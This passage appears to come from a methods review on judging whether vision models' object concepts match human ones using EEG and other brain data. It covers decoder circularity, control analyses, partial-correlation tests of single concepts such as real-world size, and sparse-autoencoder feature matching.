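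#### Categories and model size

Xiao and colleagues also sorted the pictures into 12 categories. Correlations were about 0.21 for geological formations and amphibians, and about 0.15 for vehicles and fruit. The researchers suggest that amphibians evoke richer brain responses, and that responses to fruit depend more on low-level features. But these differences in correlation don't show that the models have a more human concept of amphibians than of vehicles.

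A correlation within a category also depends on how much its pictures differ from one another. Suppose the noise variance is 20, and the true responses have a variance of 1 among amphibians and 0.5 among vehicles. A perfect model would score 0.22 for amphibians and 0.16 for vehicles. A separate noise ceiling for each category would help to rule out this explanation for a difference in scores. Even then, the score would measure how well a model predicts differences among vehicles, not how well it distinguishes vehicles from other things.

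Xiao and colleagues say that architecture contributed 3.4 times as much as the number of parameters. This figure appears to come from dividing the gap between the best and worst models, 0.055, by the gain from the smallest to the largest InternVL3 model, 0.016. But the best and worst models differ in size and training as well as architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

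The parameter counts are misleading too, because they include the language component, while the main scores come from the vision component. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-v1.5 use the same kind of vision component, and both scored 0.2102.

#### The link with benchmark scores

Models that did better on a set of vision-language tests also predicted the EEG better. Test scores accounted for 61% of the variance in how well models predicted the EEG (R² = 0.61). The relationship was strongest for creative tasks (0.63) and weakest for spatial understanding (0.40).

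The published tables give both an EEG score and a benchmark score for only 14 of the models. Recalculating R² from these scores gives about 0.54, but this drops to about 0.10 without the two LLaVA-v1.5 models, which score far below the rest on both measures. The remaining 12 models provide almost no evidence of a link between the two. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the second-highest benchmark score of the 14 but predicts the EEG less well than InternVL3-1B, which has one of the lowest.

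### The September 2026 comparison

Baghel and colleagues tested eight models with nearly the same method as Gifford and colleagues, so their scores can be compared with the earlier ones. But they kept 3,000 dimensions instead of 1,000 and took each person's highest point on the curve before averaging across people.

| Model | Design and training | Peak in 2022 | Peak in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, category labels | 0.67 | 0.677 |
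| MoCo | Convolutional, no labels | 0.66 | 0.673 |
| CORnet-S | Convolutional with feedback, category labels | 0.67 | 0.672 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, category labels | 0.66 | 0.670 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional, category labels | – | 0.667 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | Convolutional, captions | – | 0.659 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer, no labels | – | 0.656 |
| CLIP, transformer version | Transformer, captions | – | 0.640 |

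(Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture. Transformers divide it into patches and exchange information among them.)

AlexNet, the oldest network, had the highest peak neural predictivity, though the differences are small. This score probably doesn't measure how closely a model's concepts match human ones, because AlexNet's are unlikely to match them as well as DINOv2's or CLIP's do.

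The transformers reached these scores only when the researchers kept a separate embedding for every patch. When they averaged the patch embeddings, DINOv2 fell from 0.656 to 0.505 and CLIP from 0.640 to 0.478. For DINOv2, this meant losing about 41% of the variance it had explained. Averaging mostly discards information about where things are in the picture, but can keep much of the information about what they are. The large drop therefore suggests that the EEG at about 115 milliseconds depends heavily on the picture's layout. It also suggests that Xiao and colleagues lowered their scores by averaging over all parts of the picture.

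The order of the models changed after about 200 milliseconds. The deeper layers of the transformers kept predicting the EEG fairly well, while those of the convolutional networks got worse. In CORnet-S, even the final layer, named after inferior temporal cortex, did worse than the earlier ones. Baghel and colleagues suggest that sorting pictures into a fixed set of categories makes convolutional networks discard information that the brain keeps. That can't be the full explanation, since the networks trained without categories showed a similar decline. Whatever the cause, a researcher interested in object concepts would learn more from the later part of the curve than from its peak.

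### Do better models have more human concepts?

The evidence that better vision models predict EEG better is mixed, which weakens the argument that their concepts must be more human. The link that Xiao and colleagues found depends heavily on two models, and in the September comparison the older networks had slightly higher peaks. Results from other kinds of brain data are also mixed. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a moderate correlation between ImageNet accuracy and brain alignment, with alignment still rising as models approached the top of the benchmark. Linsley and colleagues found that, among the most accurate models, alignment with macaque neurons fell as accuracy rose.

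Training data may matter more than general ability. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes a large study in which training on a bigger version of ImageNet did not significantly improve alignment with the human brain. Training on pictures of objects worked much better than training on only places or faces.

Even if better models did predict EEG better, that would not show that their concepts match human ones. A new model might represent edges and positions more precisely, and so improve EEG prediction by 0.02 at 110 milliseconds, while still using grass to recognise animals. If the animals in the photographs usually stand on grass, this could even help the model predict the EEG, because responses to the grass and to the animal would occur together.

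Equal prediction scores can be just as misleading. Nakamura and colleagues used fMRI recordings of eight people who viewed the same 515 photographs several times. They identified activity patterns that reliably recurred in early and intermediate visual areas, then measured how well each model's predictions captured them. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and an untrained copy had prediction scores within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, the patterns the two networks captured differed by more than the researchers' threshold for normal variation between human brains, and in 21 of the 23 the trained network captured more. The method needs repeated measurements, which THINGS-EEG2 has, but the same differences may not be detectable in EEG because signals blur at the scalp.

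In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues warn that larger models may become better at predicting brain responses while moving away from how the brain processes images. Better prediction is therefore only a reason to look further into whether a model's concepts match human ones. The improvement is more likely to involve object categories if it appears more than 200 milliseconds after the image is shown, exceeds what an untrained copy of the model can achieve, and holds for concepts left out of the fitting. But the embedding contains many features besides "animal", and a score for the whole embedding cannot show which feature produced the improvement.

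## Keeping decoded EEG independent of the model being checked

Nearly all of the best EEG decoders, which turn an EEG response into an image embedding, learn from a vision model. They now identify pictures very accurately, but their output reflects that model as well as the brain's response.

### How researchers train and test a decoder

Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, set out the usual method. They run each training picture through a pretrained image model, such as CLIP, whose weights stay fixed. A second network takes the EEG response to the same picture and outputs a list of numbers as long as the picture's embedding. Training adjusts the EEG network so that each output lies close to the embedding of the picture the person saw and further from the embeddings of other pictures. For the response to picture i,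 it minimises

−log [ exp(cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ].

Here wᵢ is the EEG network's output, vⱼ is the embedding of picture j, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The sum covers all the pictures in a batch, often 1,024. A smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more. A second term does the reverse, matching each picture to its own EEG response.

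Suppose the response to an antelope has a similarity of 0.5 to the antelope's embedding, 0.3 to a deer's and 0.1 to a truck's. With τ = 0.1, the antelope's share of the sum is 0.87 and the loss is 0.143. If training raises the similarity to the antelope to 0.6, its share rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.055.

The standard test uses the 200 test pictures in THINGS-EEG2, whose concepts do not appear in the training data. The decoder takes the average of a person's 80 responses to one picture, and researchers rank the embeddings of all 200 pictures by their similarity to the decoder's output. The decoder is correct if the picture the person saw ranks first, which would happen 0.5% of the time by chance.

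### From 16% to 95%

NICE and ATM were among the first decoders to take this test. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* lists their scores beside those of later programs, and RPA, the program by Jin and colleagues, scored higher still:

| Decoder | Year | Tested on the person it trained on | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 2023 | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| ATM | 2024 | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| UBP | 2025 | 50.9% | 12.4% |
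| NeuroBridge | 2025 | 63.2% | 19.0% |
| Shallow Alignment | 2026 | 82.6% | 21.8% |
| RPA | 2026 | 95.4% | 35.5% |

(Papers disagree slightly about the older programs. Some give 13.8% for NICE.)

Other programs from 2026 also do well on people they trained on. Wu, Li and colleagues' DTHA, which learns from both CLIP and DINOv2, reached 92.4% (*Complementarity-Driven Dual-Teacher Hierarchical Alignment for Zero-Shot EEG-to-Image Retrieval*, 2026). *Structured Visual Target Learning For Cross-Subject eeg-to-image retrieval* (2026) measures accuracy on new people by training a decoder on nine of the ten participants and testing it on the tenth, leaving out each person in turn.

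*What Does the Brain See?* (Yadav, Lotey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a decoder's score depends on the test conditions. The decoder scored 54.8% on people it had trained on, 40.8% when trained on three of a person's sessions and tested on the fourth, and 15.3% on new people. Noise may explain part of the drop between sessions, because one session contains only about a quarter of the showings of each test picture. The larger drop for new people does not mean they have different concepts, since skulls, brain folds and electrode positions also differ between people.

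Accuracy is much lower without averaging. *Beyond Trial Averaging* (Cui, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested one decoder on people whose data it had trained on, and its accuracy fell from 83.4% with 80 showings of a picture to 14.0% with one. The paper's own method added 5.7 percentage points to the single-showing score. An accuracy above 90% therefore applies only when the decoder has 80 responses to the same picture from a person in its training data.

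Small differences between decoders mean little, because each of the 200 pictures accounts for half a percentage point. In *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026), a decoder did slightly better with 20 showings (15.5%) than with 80 (13.5%), a difference of four pictures.

### Why a match with the training target is circular

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether CLIP groups pictures as people do. They train a decoder to predict CLIP's embeddings from EEG, run it on the responses to the test pictures, and compute an RDM from its outputs. This RDM correlates strongly with CLIP's. The training would produce much of that correlation anyway, so it is weaker evidence about the brain than it appears. If CLIP gives pictures of a deer and an antelope similar embeddings, any output close to the antelope's embedding is also fairly close to the deer's. A decoder that learns to identify the right picture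 will therefore arrange its outputs much as CLIP arranges pictures, even if the EEG responses are arranged differently.

The effect can be large, as the earlier pair of systems shows. One mainly separates animals from vehicles and the other mainly separates large things from small ones. If the first is the vision model and the second is noise-free EEG, a linear decoder trained by regression can reproduce the model's embeddings exactly by amplifying the EEG's weak animal signal and shrinking its strong size signal. Decoding then raises the correlation between their squared distances from −0.48 to 1.00.

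Real decoders can't copy their target this well, because the EEG is noisy and the contrastive loss doesn't require an exact copy, but they are biased in the same direction. This bias also affects comparisons between models. A decoder trained on CLIP gives CLIP an advantage over DINOv2, and probably a smaller one to models that resemble CLIP.

A decoder trained on the background-colour network's embeddings would learn to detect large green areas from the EEG, so it would group the responses to most animals together. The decoded EEG would then match the network's embeddings and seem to confirm that the network has a human concept of animals, even though the decoder had only detected the green backgrounds that the network uses.

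#### When the target moves as well

In some newer decoders, the image side also changes during training. *Shrinking the Teacher* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a small trainable network, called an adapter, between CLIP and the comparison with EEG. The adapter compresses CLIP's embeddings into a form the EEG network can match more easily. The decoder reached 60.2%.

Preserving CLIP's original layout made the decoder less accurate. When Wu and colleagues added a connection that carried the original embedding past the adapter, accuracy fell from 59.6% to about 54%. Accuracy also fell steadily as they increased a penalty for changing the similarities between pictures. The cosine similarity between an EEG output and the matching picture averaged 0.52 with the adapter and 0.20 for UBP, which has no adapter. Both used the same recordings, so the higher similarity came from the training method.

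A match between such a decoder's outputs and its adapted target is therefore not even a match with CLIP itself. DTHA has the same problem, because Wu and colleagues trained the weights that combine CLIP's embeddings of 12 blurred versions of each picture with features from 15 layers of DINOv2.

### What success on unseen concepts does show

The retrieval scores are still informative despite the circularity. A decoder that has never trained on an antelope can reliably pick out the antelope only if the EEG response contains information about that picture. As a control, *Brain-to-Image Generation* shuffled the EEG responses so that they no longer matched the right pictures. The real responses gave much higher accuracy. EEG therefore contains information related to the image embeddings, in a form that generalizes to new concepts.

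But that information does not have to be about concepts. In principle, a decoder could find the right picture from properties such as whether the top left corner is bright. Eight yes-or-no properties are enough to give 200 pictures different codes, because 2⁸ is 256.

*Neuroscience-inspired Staged Representation Learning with Disentangled Coarse- and Fine-Grained Semantics* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens to some extent. One part of its decoder learns from the first block of an image network, which mostly represents simple visual features. On its own, this part picked the right test picture 27.9% of the time, slightly better than ATM. The researchers then added 11 more pictures of each concept, for a total of 2,400. With these added, its first choice showed the right concept only 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A decoder can evidently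 score 28% on the standard test with almost no usable information about concepts.

Failure on the test is also hard to interpret, because a distinction CLIP makes may be present in the EEG recording even when the decoder fails to reproduce it. Cui and colleagues averaged four responses to each picture, and their decoder picked the right picture 43.5% of the time. They then used the same averages to search among 200 decoded EEG responses, each based on separate showings of a picture. The response to the same picture came first 76.5% of the time. The decoded EEG therefore contained information that identified the picture but did not align well with the picture's embedding.

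### What the choice of target reveals

The same EEG network's accuracy can vary widely with its training target. Rajabi and colleagues trained NICE's EEG network to match several image models, before and after those models were fine-tuned with DreamSim, a method that uses people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 28.6% to 42.5% with CLIP as the target, and from 20.6% to 41.9% with DINOv2. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of six image targets and four EEG networks.

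Two other methods of aligning models with people, gLocal and Harmonization, performed about as well as no alignment, so the gain from DreamSim doesn't show that models with more human-like concepts generally match the brain better. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the judgements behind DreamSim capture quick impressions of shape, orientation and colour, which are also what EEG is likely to record when each picture appears for only 100 milliseconds. The gain was also less consistent for new people, at 3.5 points with CLIP (7.9% to 11.4%) but close to zero with DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2.

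The choice of layer matters even more. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* reports 17.5% accuracy with DINOv2's final layer and about 58 points more with its best intermediate layer. Accuracy rose and then fell with depth in all the image models. The researchers chose layers using results on the test pictures, which inflates the best scores somewhat but is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

As decoders were trained on deeper layers, more of their top five choices came from the same broad category as the picture the person saw, such as animals or vehicles. This share kept rising even as accuracy at finding the exact picture fell. For one participant's response to an ostrich, a decoder trained on an intermediate layer picked the ostrich first, but its other choices included a baby's crib and a table, which also have slender legs. A decoder trained on the final layer chose almost entirely animals,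 including sheep, pigeons and dogs.

Both decoders used the same recordings, but one made the person's response appear to group ostriches with furniture, while the other made it appear to group them with animals. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect from the circularity argument, since the decoder's target strongly influences which pictures seem alike in decoded EEG.

Wu and colleagues found similar errors in another participant. For a picture of basil, the decoder's top three choices included a cleat and a pear, both also green. For a dragonfly, they included a balance beam and wheat, which shared its long shape and fine texture. For a face mask with a grid pattern, the second choice was a laundry basket. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often colour or texture outweighs category, and in other cases the top choices for an animal were mostly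 animals. The errors may also partly reflect the decoder's target, because the researchers blurred the pictures before giving them to CLIP, and blurring removes detail but leaves colours and large shapes.

Blurring itself raised accuracy from 48.2% to 59.6% for the full program. Its original justification was that people don't perceive every detail of a picture. But a change that makes a target easier to decode does not necessarily make it more like human vision. In *Multi-Level Bidirectional Biomimetic Learning for EEG-Based Visual Decoding*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the blur more biological by increasing it away from the centre of the picture, as happens in human vision. Their decoder scored 80.5% with this blur and 86.2% when they used random noise instead.

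The focus on finding the exact picture can also steer decoders away from concepts. *MindAlign* adds written descriptions of the pictures to its decoder's training. Giving the text more weight made the decoder better at finding the right description, but the researchers kept the weight at 0.1 because the field concentrates on finding pictures. A researcher studying concepts should probably give the text more weight.

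### Keeping the reference independent

The safest option is to compare the vision model with undecoded EEG, using RSA or an encoding model. RSA uses distances computed from the EEG alone, and an encoding model predicts voltages that no vision model has altered. A decoder is still useful beforehand to check that the recordings contain information about the pictures.

If a researcher needs decoded EEG, the decoder should learn from a target unrelated to the model being checked. A different vision model is only a partial solution, because models trained on similar photographs may share mistakes. If the model being checked is CLIP, another version of CLIP would be nearly as bad a target as CLIP itself. Text is further removed from a vision model. However, CLIP's text encoder was trained together with its image encoder, so a language model trained without pictures would be a better source. Gao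 and colleagues show that EEG can support a text target to some extent. They trained part of their decoder to match CLIP's embeddings of concept names, and it picked the right name out of 200 for 10.35% of the pictures.

A researcher could also train the decoder to predict human judgements, describing each concept by its scores on the 68 dimensions that Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues derived from people's odd-one-out choices. All ten training pictures of an antelope would then have the same target, so the decoder would have to find something they share. The resulting layout would come largely from the odd-one-out choices, so it would add little evidence about how people group things beyond the choices themselves. It would show whether the EEG contains the information needed to recover those groupings, and it would not favour any vision model in advance.

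A researcher comparing two models can also train a separate decoder on each target and compare both models with every decoder's output. Here are some invented correlations:

| Decoder's target | Match with model A | Match with model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Human judgements | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Model A does better in the first row and model B in the second because each row uses a decoder trained on that model, so neither row shows which model is more human-like. Only the third row is a fair comparison. Model A does better there, provided the difference is larger than the uncertainty from people and pictures.

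#### Controls that change the target

Shuffling the EEG responses tests whether retrieval depends on the EEG, but not where the layout of the outputs comes from. Researchers have to change the target and retrain the decoder to test that.

One control is to train a second EEG decoder to predict the embeddings of an untrained copy of the vision model. Those embeddings still reflect edges and brightness, so the second decoder may well beat chance. If its predictions match them almost as well as the original decoder's predictions match the trained model's embeddings, the original match is poor evidence of learned concepts.

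Another control stretches some dimensions of the target embeddings and shrinks others, which changes their layout but keeps their information. In the two-signal example, a decoder could match either a target that emphasises animals or one that emphasises size with a correlation of 1.00, even though the two targets correlate at −0.48 with each other. If decoded EEG matches the altered layout about as well as the original, the match provides little evidence about the layout in the brain.

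A fully scrambled target gives each training picture the embedding of another picture chosen at random. Nothing useful should then carry over to new concepts, so accuracy should be about 0.5%. A clearly higher score would suggest that information about the test pictures leaked into training.

#### Several pictures of each concept

None of these controls shows whether the decoder has picked up the concept "antelope" or only the particular antelope picture in the test set. The enlarged set of 2,400 pictures, with 12 per concept, helps distinguish the two. The full decoder by Gao and colleagues scored 55.0% on the standard test. On the enlarged set, its first choice showed the right concept only 17.1% of the time and was the exact picture 5.9% of the time. Part of the drop is due to the larger number of wrong answers to choose from, which would hurt any noisy decoder.

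The two lower scores also show what kind of information the decoder used. If it had relied only on the concept, it would have found the exact picture in one twelfth of the cases where it got the concept right, or 1.4% of the time overall. It did so about four times as often, so it also used details of the individual picture. It got the concept right 17.1% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so its output also had something in common with other pictures of the same concept. This could be the object itself or a typical colour or background.

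The EEG responses in this test still came from one picture per concept. A stricter test would hold out some of the training concepts in THINGS-EEG2, which have ten pictures each. The researcher would decode the response to one antelope picture, remove that picture from the candidates so that recognising it would not help, and check whether the other nine antelope pictures rank above pictures of other things. The responses would be noisier, because each training picture was shown far fewer times.

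## Testing a single concept rather than the whole embedding

RSA, encoding models and decoders all produce a score for a whole embedding, and that score may hardly depend on any particular concept. Lu and Golomb (2025) found this in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, a study of how people and networks represent object size. They repeated their RSA comparison of the EEG with ResNet and CLIP while holding constant each object's real size, its size in the picture and its distance from the viewer. The correlations barely changed, although the EEG and both models reflected all three properties. A model with no information about real size would probably have scored about as well.

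One reason to test a single concept is that embeddings also contain many features that nobody can name. Mahner, Lam and colleagues removed a model's dimensions one at a time and measured how much of the model's similarity table they could no longer reproduce. Dimensions that many models share mattered no more than those found in only a few, and human raters could make no sense of 78% of the least shared ones. An RSA score for the whole embedding therefore depends about as much on these rarely shared dimensions as on "animal" or "food".

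### The procedure

Testing one concept takes six steps:

1. Give every picture a value for the concept, using a source that is independent of the model, such as people's ratings. For a yes-or-no concept such as "animal", the value is 1 or 0.
2. Build an RDM whose entries are the differences between the pictures' values.
3. Build RDMs in the same way for rival properties that tend to vary with the concept, such as background colour.
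4. At each time point, correlate the concept's RDM with the EEG's RDM while holding the rivals constant.
5. Do the same with the model's RDM at each layer.
6. Repeat the test on new pictures that played no part in choosing the concept, the layer or the time window.

Steps 4 and 5 use a partial correlation. With one rival, it is

r(E,C | B) = [r(E,C) − r(E,B) × r(C,B)] / √([1 − r(E,B)²] × [1 − r(C,B)²]),

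where E is the RDM of the EEG (or the model), C is the concept's RDM and B is the rival's.

Suppose half the pictures show animals and half show vehicles, and nine in ten have the usual background. The RDMs for "animal" and "green background" then correlate at about 0.64. If the EEG's RDM correlates at 0.20 with each, its partial correlation with "animal" is 0.10, so the EEG contains some information about animals beyond the background. The background-colour network's RDM might correlate at 0.80 with the background and 0.51 with "animal". Since 0.80 × 0.64 is also 0.51, its partial correlation with "animal" is zero, and the test correctly shows that the network lacks the concept. A whole-embedding comparison would still show a positive correlation of about 0.16 between the network and the EEG, because both respond to the background.

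If every picture had the usual background, the two RDMs would be identical and the formula would give 0/0. No statistical method can separate two properties that always occur together, so it is better to include pictures in which one occurs without the other.

Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, used pictures of this kind to separate animacy from shape. Earlier picture sets mixed up shape and category, because the faces were stubby and most of the bodies were spiky. The new set had 52 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and manmade objects, with equal numbers of stubby and spiky ones in each category. Twenty people saw each picture 80 times. The researchers trained a classifier to tell animate from inanimate things only on EEG responses to stubby objects, then tested it on responses to spiky ones, and vice versa. This also covers step 6, since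 every test picture is new to the classifier. In the running example, a researcher would train the classifier on animals and vehicles photographed on grass and test it on those photographed on roads.

Kidder and colleagues found that information about shape appeared earlier in the EEG than information about animacy, and faded sooner. When people saw only silhouettes of the same objects, shape information became dominant and animacy information weakened. How clearly a concept shows up in EEG therefore depends on the pictures as well as on the people viewing them.

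### Real-world size

Lu and Golomb's study shows how the procedure works on existing recordings. People know that a ferry is larger than an apple even when the apple takes up more of the picture. But large things tend to be further from the camera, so an apparent response to real size may be a response to distance.

The researchers used the EEG responses of the ten people in THINGS-EEG2 to the 200 test pictures. Each concept has only one picture, but that matters less for a property such as size, which every picture has to some degree. They used classifier accuracy as the distance. The analysis covered 17 electrodes at the back of the head and ended 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

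| Property | Measure | Match with EEG | Match with the other two held constant | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Real-world size divided by retinal size | 60–130 and 180–230 ms | 60–130 and 270–300 ms | 87 ms |
| Retinal size | Length of the object's diagonal in the picture | 70–210 ms | 90–200 ms | 138 ms |
| Real-world size | Ratings from an online study of 2,010 other people | 90–120 and 170–240 ms | 170–240 ms | 206 ms |

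(The peaks are those of the partial correlations.)

Real-world size seems to appear at 90 milliseconds in the plain correlations. That early match disappeared when the researchers held the other two properties constant, so it probably came from those properties, but the later match remained. All three peaks differed significantly from one another across the ten people.

The measure of depth is the weak point because it relies on size ratings that follow a roughly logarithmic scale. A grain of sand scores 100 and a subway train 423, so if the two took up equal space in their pictures, the train would count as only 4.2 times as far away as the sand. Differences in measured depth therefore probably reflect retinal size more than actual distance. Lu and Golomb acknowledge that the measure is a proxy and suggest asking people to judge depth directly.

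Controlling for a poorly measured property removes only part of its effect. Suppose the EEG responds only to true depth, with a correlation of 0.30, and true depth correlates at 0.64 with real-world size. Holding true depth constant would give size a partial correlation of zero. But if the researchers' measure correlated at only 0.80 with true depth, size's partial correlation would be 0.08, even though the EEG contained no separate information about size. Depth also matched the EEG between 180 and 230 milliseconds until the researchers held the other properties constant, so whether that later match reflects size depends on how well they measured depth.

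#### The same properties in networks and words

In both ResNet and CLIP, the early layers reflected retinal size and depth, and the late layers mainly reflected real-world size. The researchers then cut the objects out of their backgrounds and ran the networks again. All the correlations fell, and the correlation with depth almost disappeared. The late layers still reflected real-world size, so the networks had not simply inferred it from the backgrounds. The EEG participants never saw the cut-out objects, so nobody knows whether the networks would still have matched their responses without the backgrounds.

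Lu and Golomb also tested Word2Vec, a language model that gives each word an embedding based on how people use it in text. They entered only the names of the objects. The resulting RDM had partial correlations of 0.187 with real-world size, −0.006 with retinal size and −0.004 with depth. The near-zero results are reassuring, because the word "apple" contains no information about how large an apple looks in a particular photograph. The correlation with real-world size suggests that size is partly something people know about objects, beyond what they see.

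The Word2Vec RDM matched the EEG from 90 to 300 milliseconds. With the early and late layers of both networks held constant, it still matched from 100 to 190 and from 250 to 300 milliseconds. So the EEG reflects something about the kind of object that these layers do not capture, at least in the distances between their responses.

The significance tests for the networks and Word2Vec are too lenient. The researchers shuffled the 19,900 entries of each RDM individually, which treats them as independent, so a correlation of about 0.012 would count as significant. Shuffling the picture labels would be fairer. The correlation of 0.187 would very likely pass that test, but some weaker effects might not.

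Finding size in both the EEG and a model also doesn't show that the two contain the *same* information about size. If the EEG correlates at 0.2 with the ratings and the model at 0.3, the correlation between the EEG and the model could still be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.99. A more direct test would use the model's mistakes. A researcher could fit a weighted sum that predicts size from the model's embeddings, then look for new pictures it gets wrong. If it predicts that a toy car is large, and the EEG response to the toy car also resembles responses to large things, the model and the EEG share more than a correlation with the ratings.

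### Features that a model is missing

The same approach can show what a model lacks. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* (Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023) tests whether features that people can easily name explain brain responses that networks do not. It uses MEG recordings of 15 people viewing 92 objects on a plain grey background, and estimates which part of the visual cortex each signal came from.

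One group of volunteers described the objects, and a second group checked which descriptions applied to which pictures. After merging descriptions that nearly always went together, the researchers had 119 features, such as "eye" and "wheel", and 110 categories, such as "dog". They made an RDM from each of the 229 labels, setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if both or neither had the label, and 1 otherwise. The competing set contained 26 RDMs from the layers of CORnet-Z and CORnet-R, two networks related to CORnet-S. For each set, the researchers fitted weights on 84 pictures and predicted the distances among the other eight, then repeated this with different pictures left out.

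In the early visual areas, the networks explained the responses better than the labels did between 66 and 128 milliseconds. In the higher areas, which are important for recognising objects, the labels explained the responses better for most of the time between 146 and 488 milliseconds, and the networks explained nothing that the labels did not. The labels' advantage came from those for parts of objects and everyday categories such as "dog". Labels for colour, texture and shape explained nothing in the higher areas.

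This is good evidence that the networks' distances give too little weight to features such as "eye", but weaker evidence that the networks lack them. Every label had its own weight, but the networks had only one per layer (or one per layer and time step in CORnet-R), so the analysis could not have amplified a faint "eye" feature without amplifying everything else in its layer. Testing on new pictures prevents overfitting but doesn't remove the labels' advantage. Both networks are also small by current standards and learned only to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so the result may not apply to newer models.

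When a vision model fails to explain part of an EEG response, the missing information may be about contours or texture rather than a concept. In *Look Closer, Align Better*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for information in the THINGS-EEG2 recordings that CLIP's embeddings did not capture. They compared only pictures of the same concept, such as one antelope with another, so differences between concepts could not produce a match. After controlling for CLIP's features, they found that the EEG still matched simple measures of the pictures' visual structure, especially early in the response. Adding edge directions, texture or contours to CLIP's features also improved predictions of the EEG, but adding two other visual measures did not. The unexplained part of a response therefore counts as a missing concept only if a concept's RDM explains it and these visual properties do not.

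### Matching learned features one by one

The tests so far start from a concept that people have chosen. A researcher can also start from the features that a model has learned and compare each one with brain activity. One way to extract such features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given picture. Training minimises

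‖Â − A‖² + α‖Z‖₁,

where A is the embedding, Z is the list of features and Â is the embedding rebuilt from Z. The first term keeps the rebuilt embedding accurate, and the second pushes most features towards zero. The hope is that each remaining feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer of six vision models. They compared the features with fMRI recordings of eight people, who each viewed thousands of photographs of scenes. For every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they looked for the feature whose activity across the photographs rose and fell most similarly to the voxel's. The highest similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average over voxels was about 0.24. Features that best matched a face-selective region responded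 most strongly to faces, and they found similar agreement for bodies, scenes, words and food.

Choosing the best of many features inflates the similarity, but not by enough to explain this result. The autoencoders for CLIP's transformer have about 147,000 features across its 12 layers. If none of them were related to brain activity, the best would still reach a similarity of about 0.05 by chance over 9,000 photographs. The average for this model was 0.23. A match could still have the wrong cause, because the comparison did not control for other properties that might explain it. The similarity is also modest. At 0.24, the best feature accounts for about 6% of the variance in a voxel's measured response.

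*BrainExplore* (2025) extracts activity patterns from fMRI responses with sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, then identifies the concepts that best explain them. In a region that responds to bodies, these concepts included "brushing teeth", "hands" and "surfing". A researcher could look for the same concepts in a vision model, so that the choice of concepts wouldn't depend on the model.

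The dimensions that recur across vision models have been tested in less detail. Mahner, Lam and colleagues split each model's 50 dimensions into two halves by how widely other models shared them, and found that the more widely shared half better predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex. Because they compared whole halves, the result doesn't show that any particular dimension, such as "animal", has a counterpart in the monkeys' brains.

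Nobody appears to have published a one-by-one comparison of learned features with EEG. Chance matches would be a much greater problem if researchers used the 200 test pictures in THINGS-EEG2. With so few pictures, the best of 147,000 unrelated features would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the voltage at an electrode, so researchers would have to choose the feature on one set of pictures and test it on another. Volume conduction also makes an electrode less likely than a voxel to follow a single feature.

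The shared dimensions would be easier to test, because there are only 50 per model. Mahner, Lam and colleagues have released every model's scores for their 22,248 photographs, and THINGS-EEG contains responses to the same number of photographs from the same database. If the two sets of photographs are the same or nearly the same, the comparison would need no new EEG recordings.

### What EEG adds to human judgements

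Asking people which things are alike is simpler. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.70 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. The answers cover 1,854 kinds of object, with one picture of each. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the answers can cover less than half a percent of them.

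The researchers used the answers to give each object a score on 66 dimensions, such as "colourful" and "animal-related". These scores predicted 64% of new choices, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers estimated that differences between people limit prediction accuracy to about 68%, so the scores gave nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. People who saw the same three objects again made the same choice 86% of the time, though memory may have helped because the repeat came only 16 to 20 questions later. Even so, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that people differ consistently in how they group things, and that the 66 dimensions describe an average across people.

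For most questions about how a model groups objects, these answers are a better first reference than EEG. They are about grouping, they come from far more people, and they avoid the blurring that the skull causes in EEG signals. EEG is useful for what the answers leave out. The next section, on model recovery, covers whether the answers can distinguish similar models.

The answers do not show when a property begins to affect the brain's response. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* (Teichmann, Hebart and Baker, 2025) measured this for all 66 dimensions using MEG recordings of four people. It trained a linear model to predict each picture's score on every dimension from the brain response, then tested the model on a session left out of the training. All 66 dimensions were detectable at some point. Colours and "plant-related" peaked at about 125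 milliseconds, while "food-related" and "transportation-related" rose slowly to a peak at about 300. When the model was trained on one person and tested on the others, early responses carried over well, but most responses after about 200 milliseconds carried over less well.

The late EEG responses are the most relevant to concepts, but they vary between people, so an average over ten people may blur a concept that each of them has. Comparing the model with each person separately would avoid this, though the data would be noisier.

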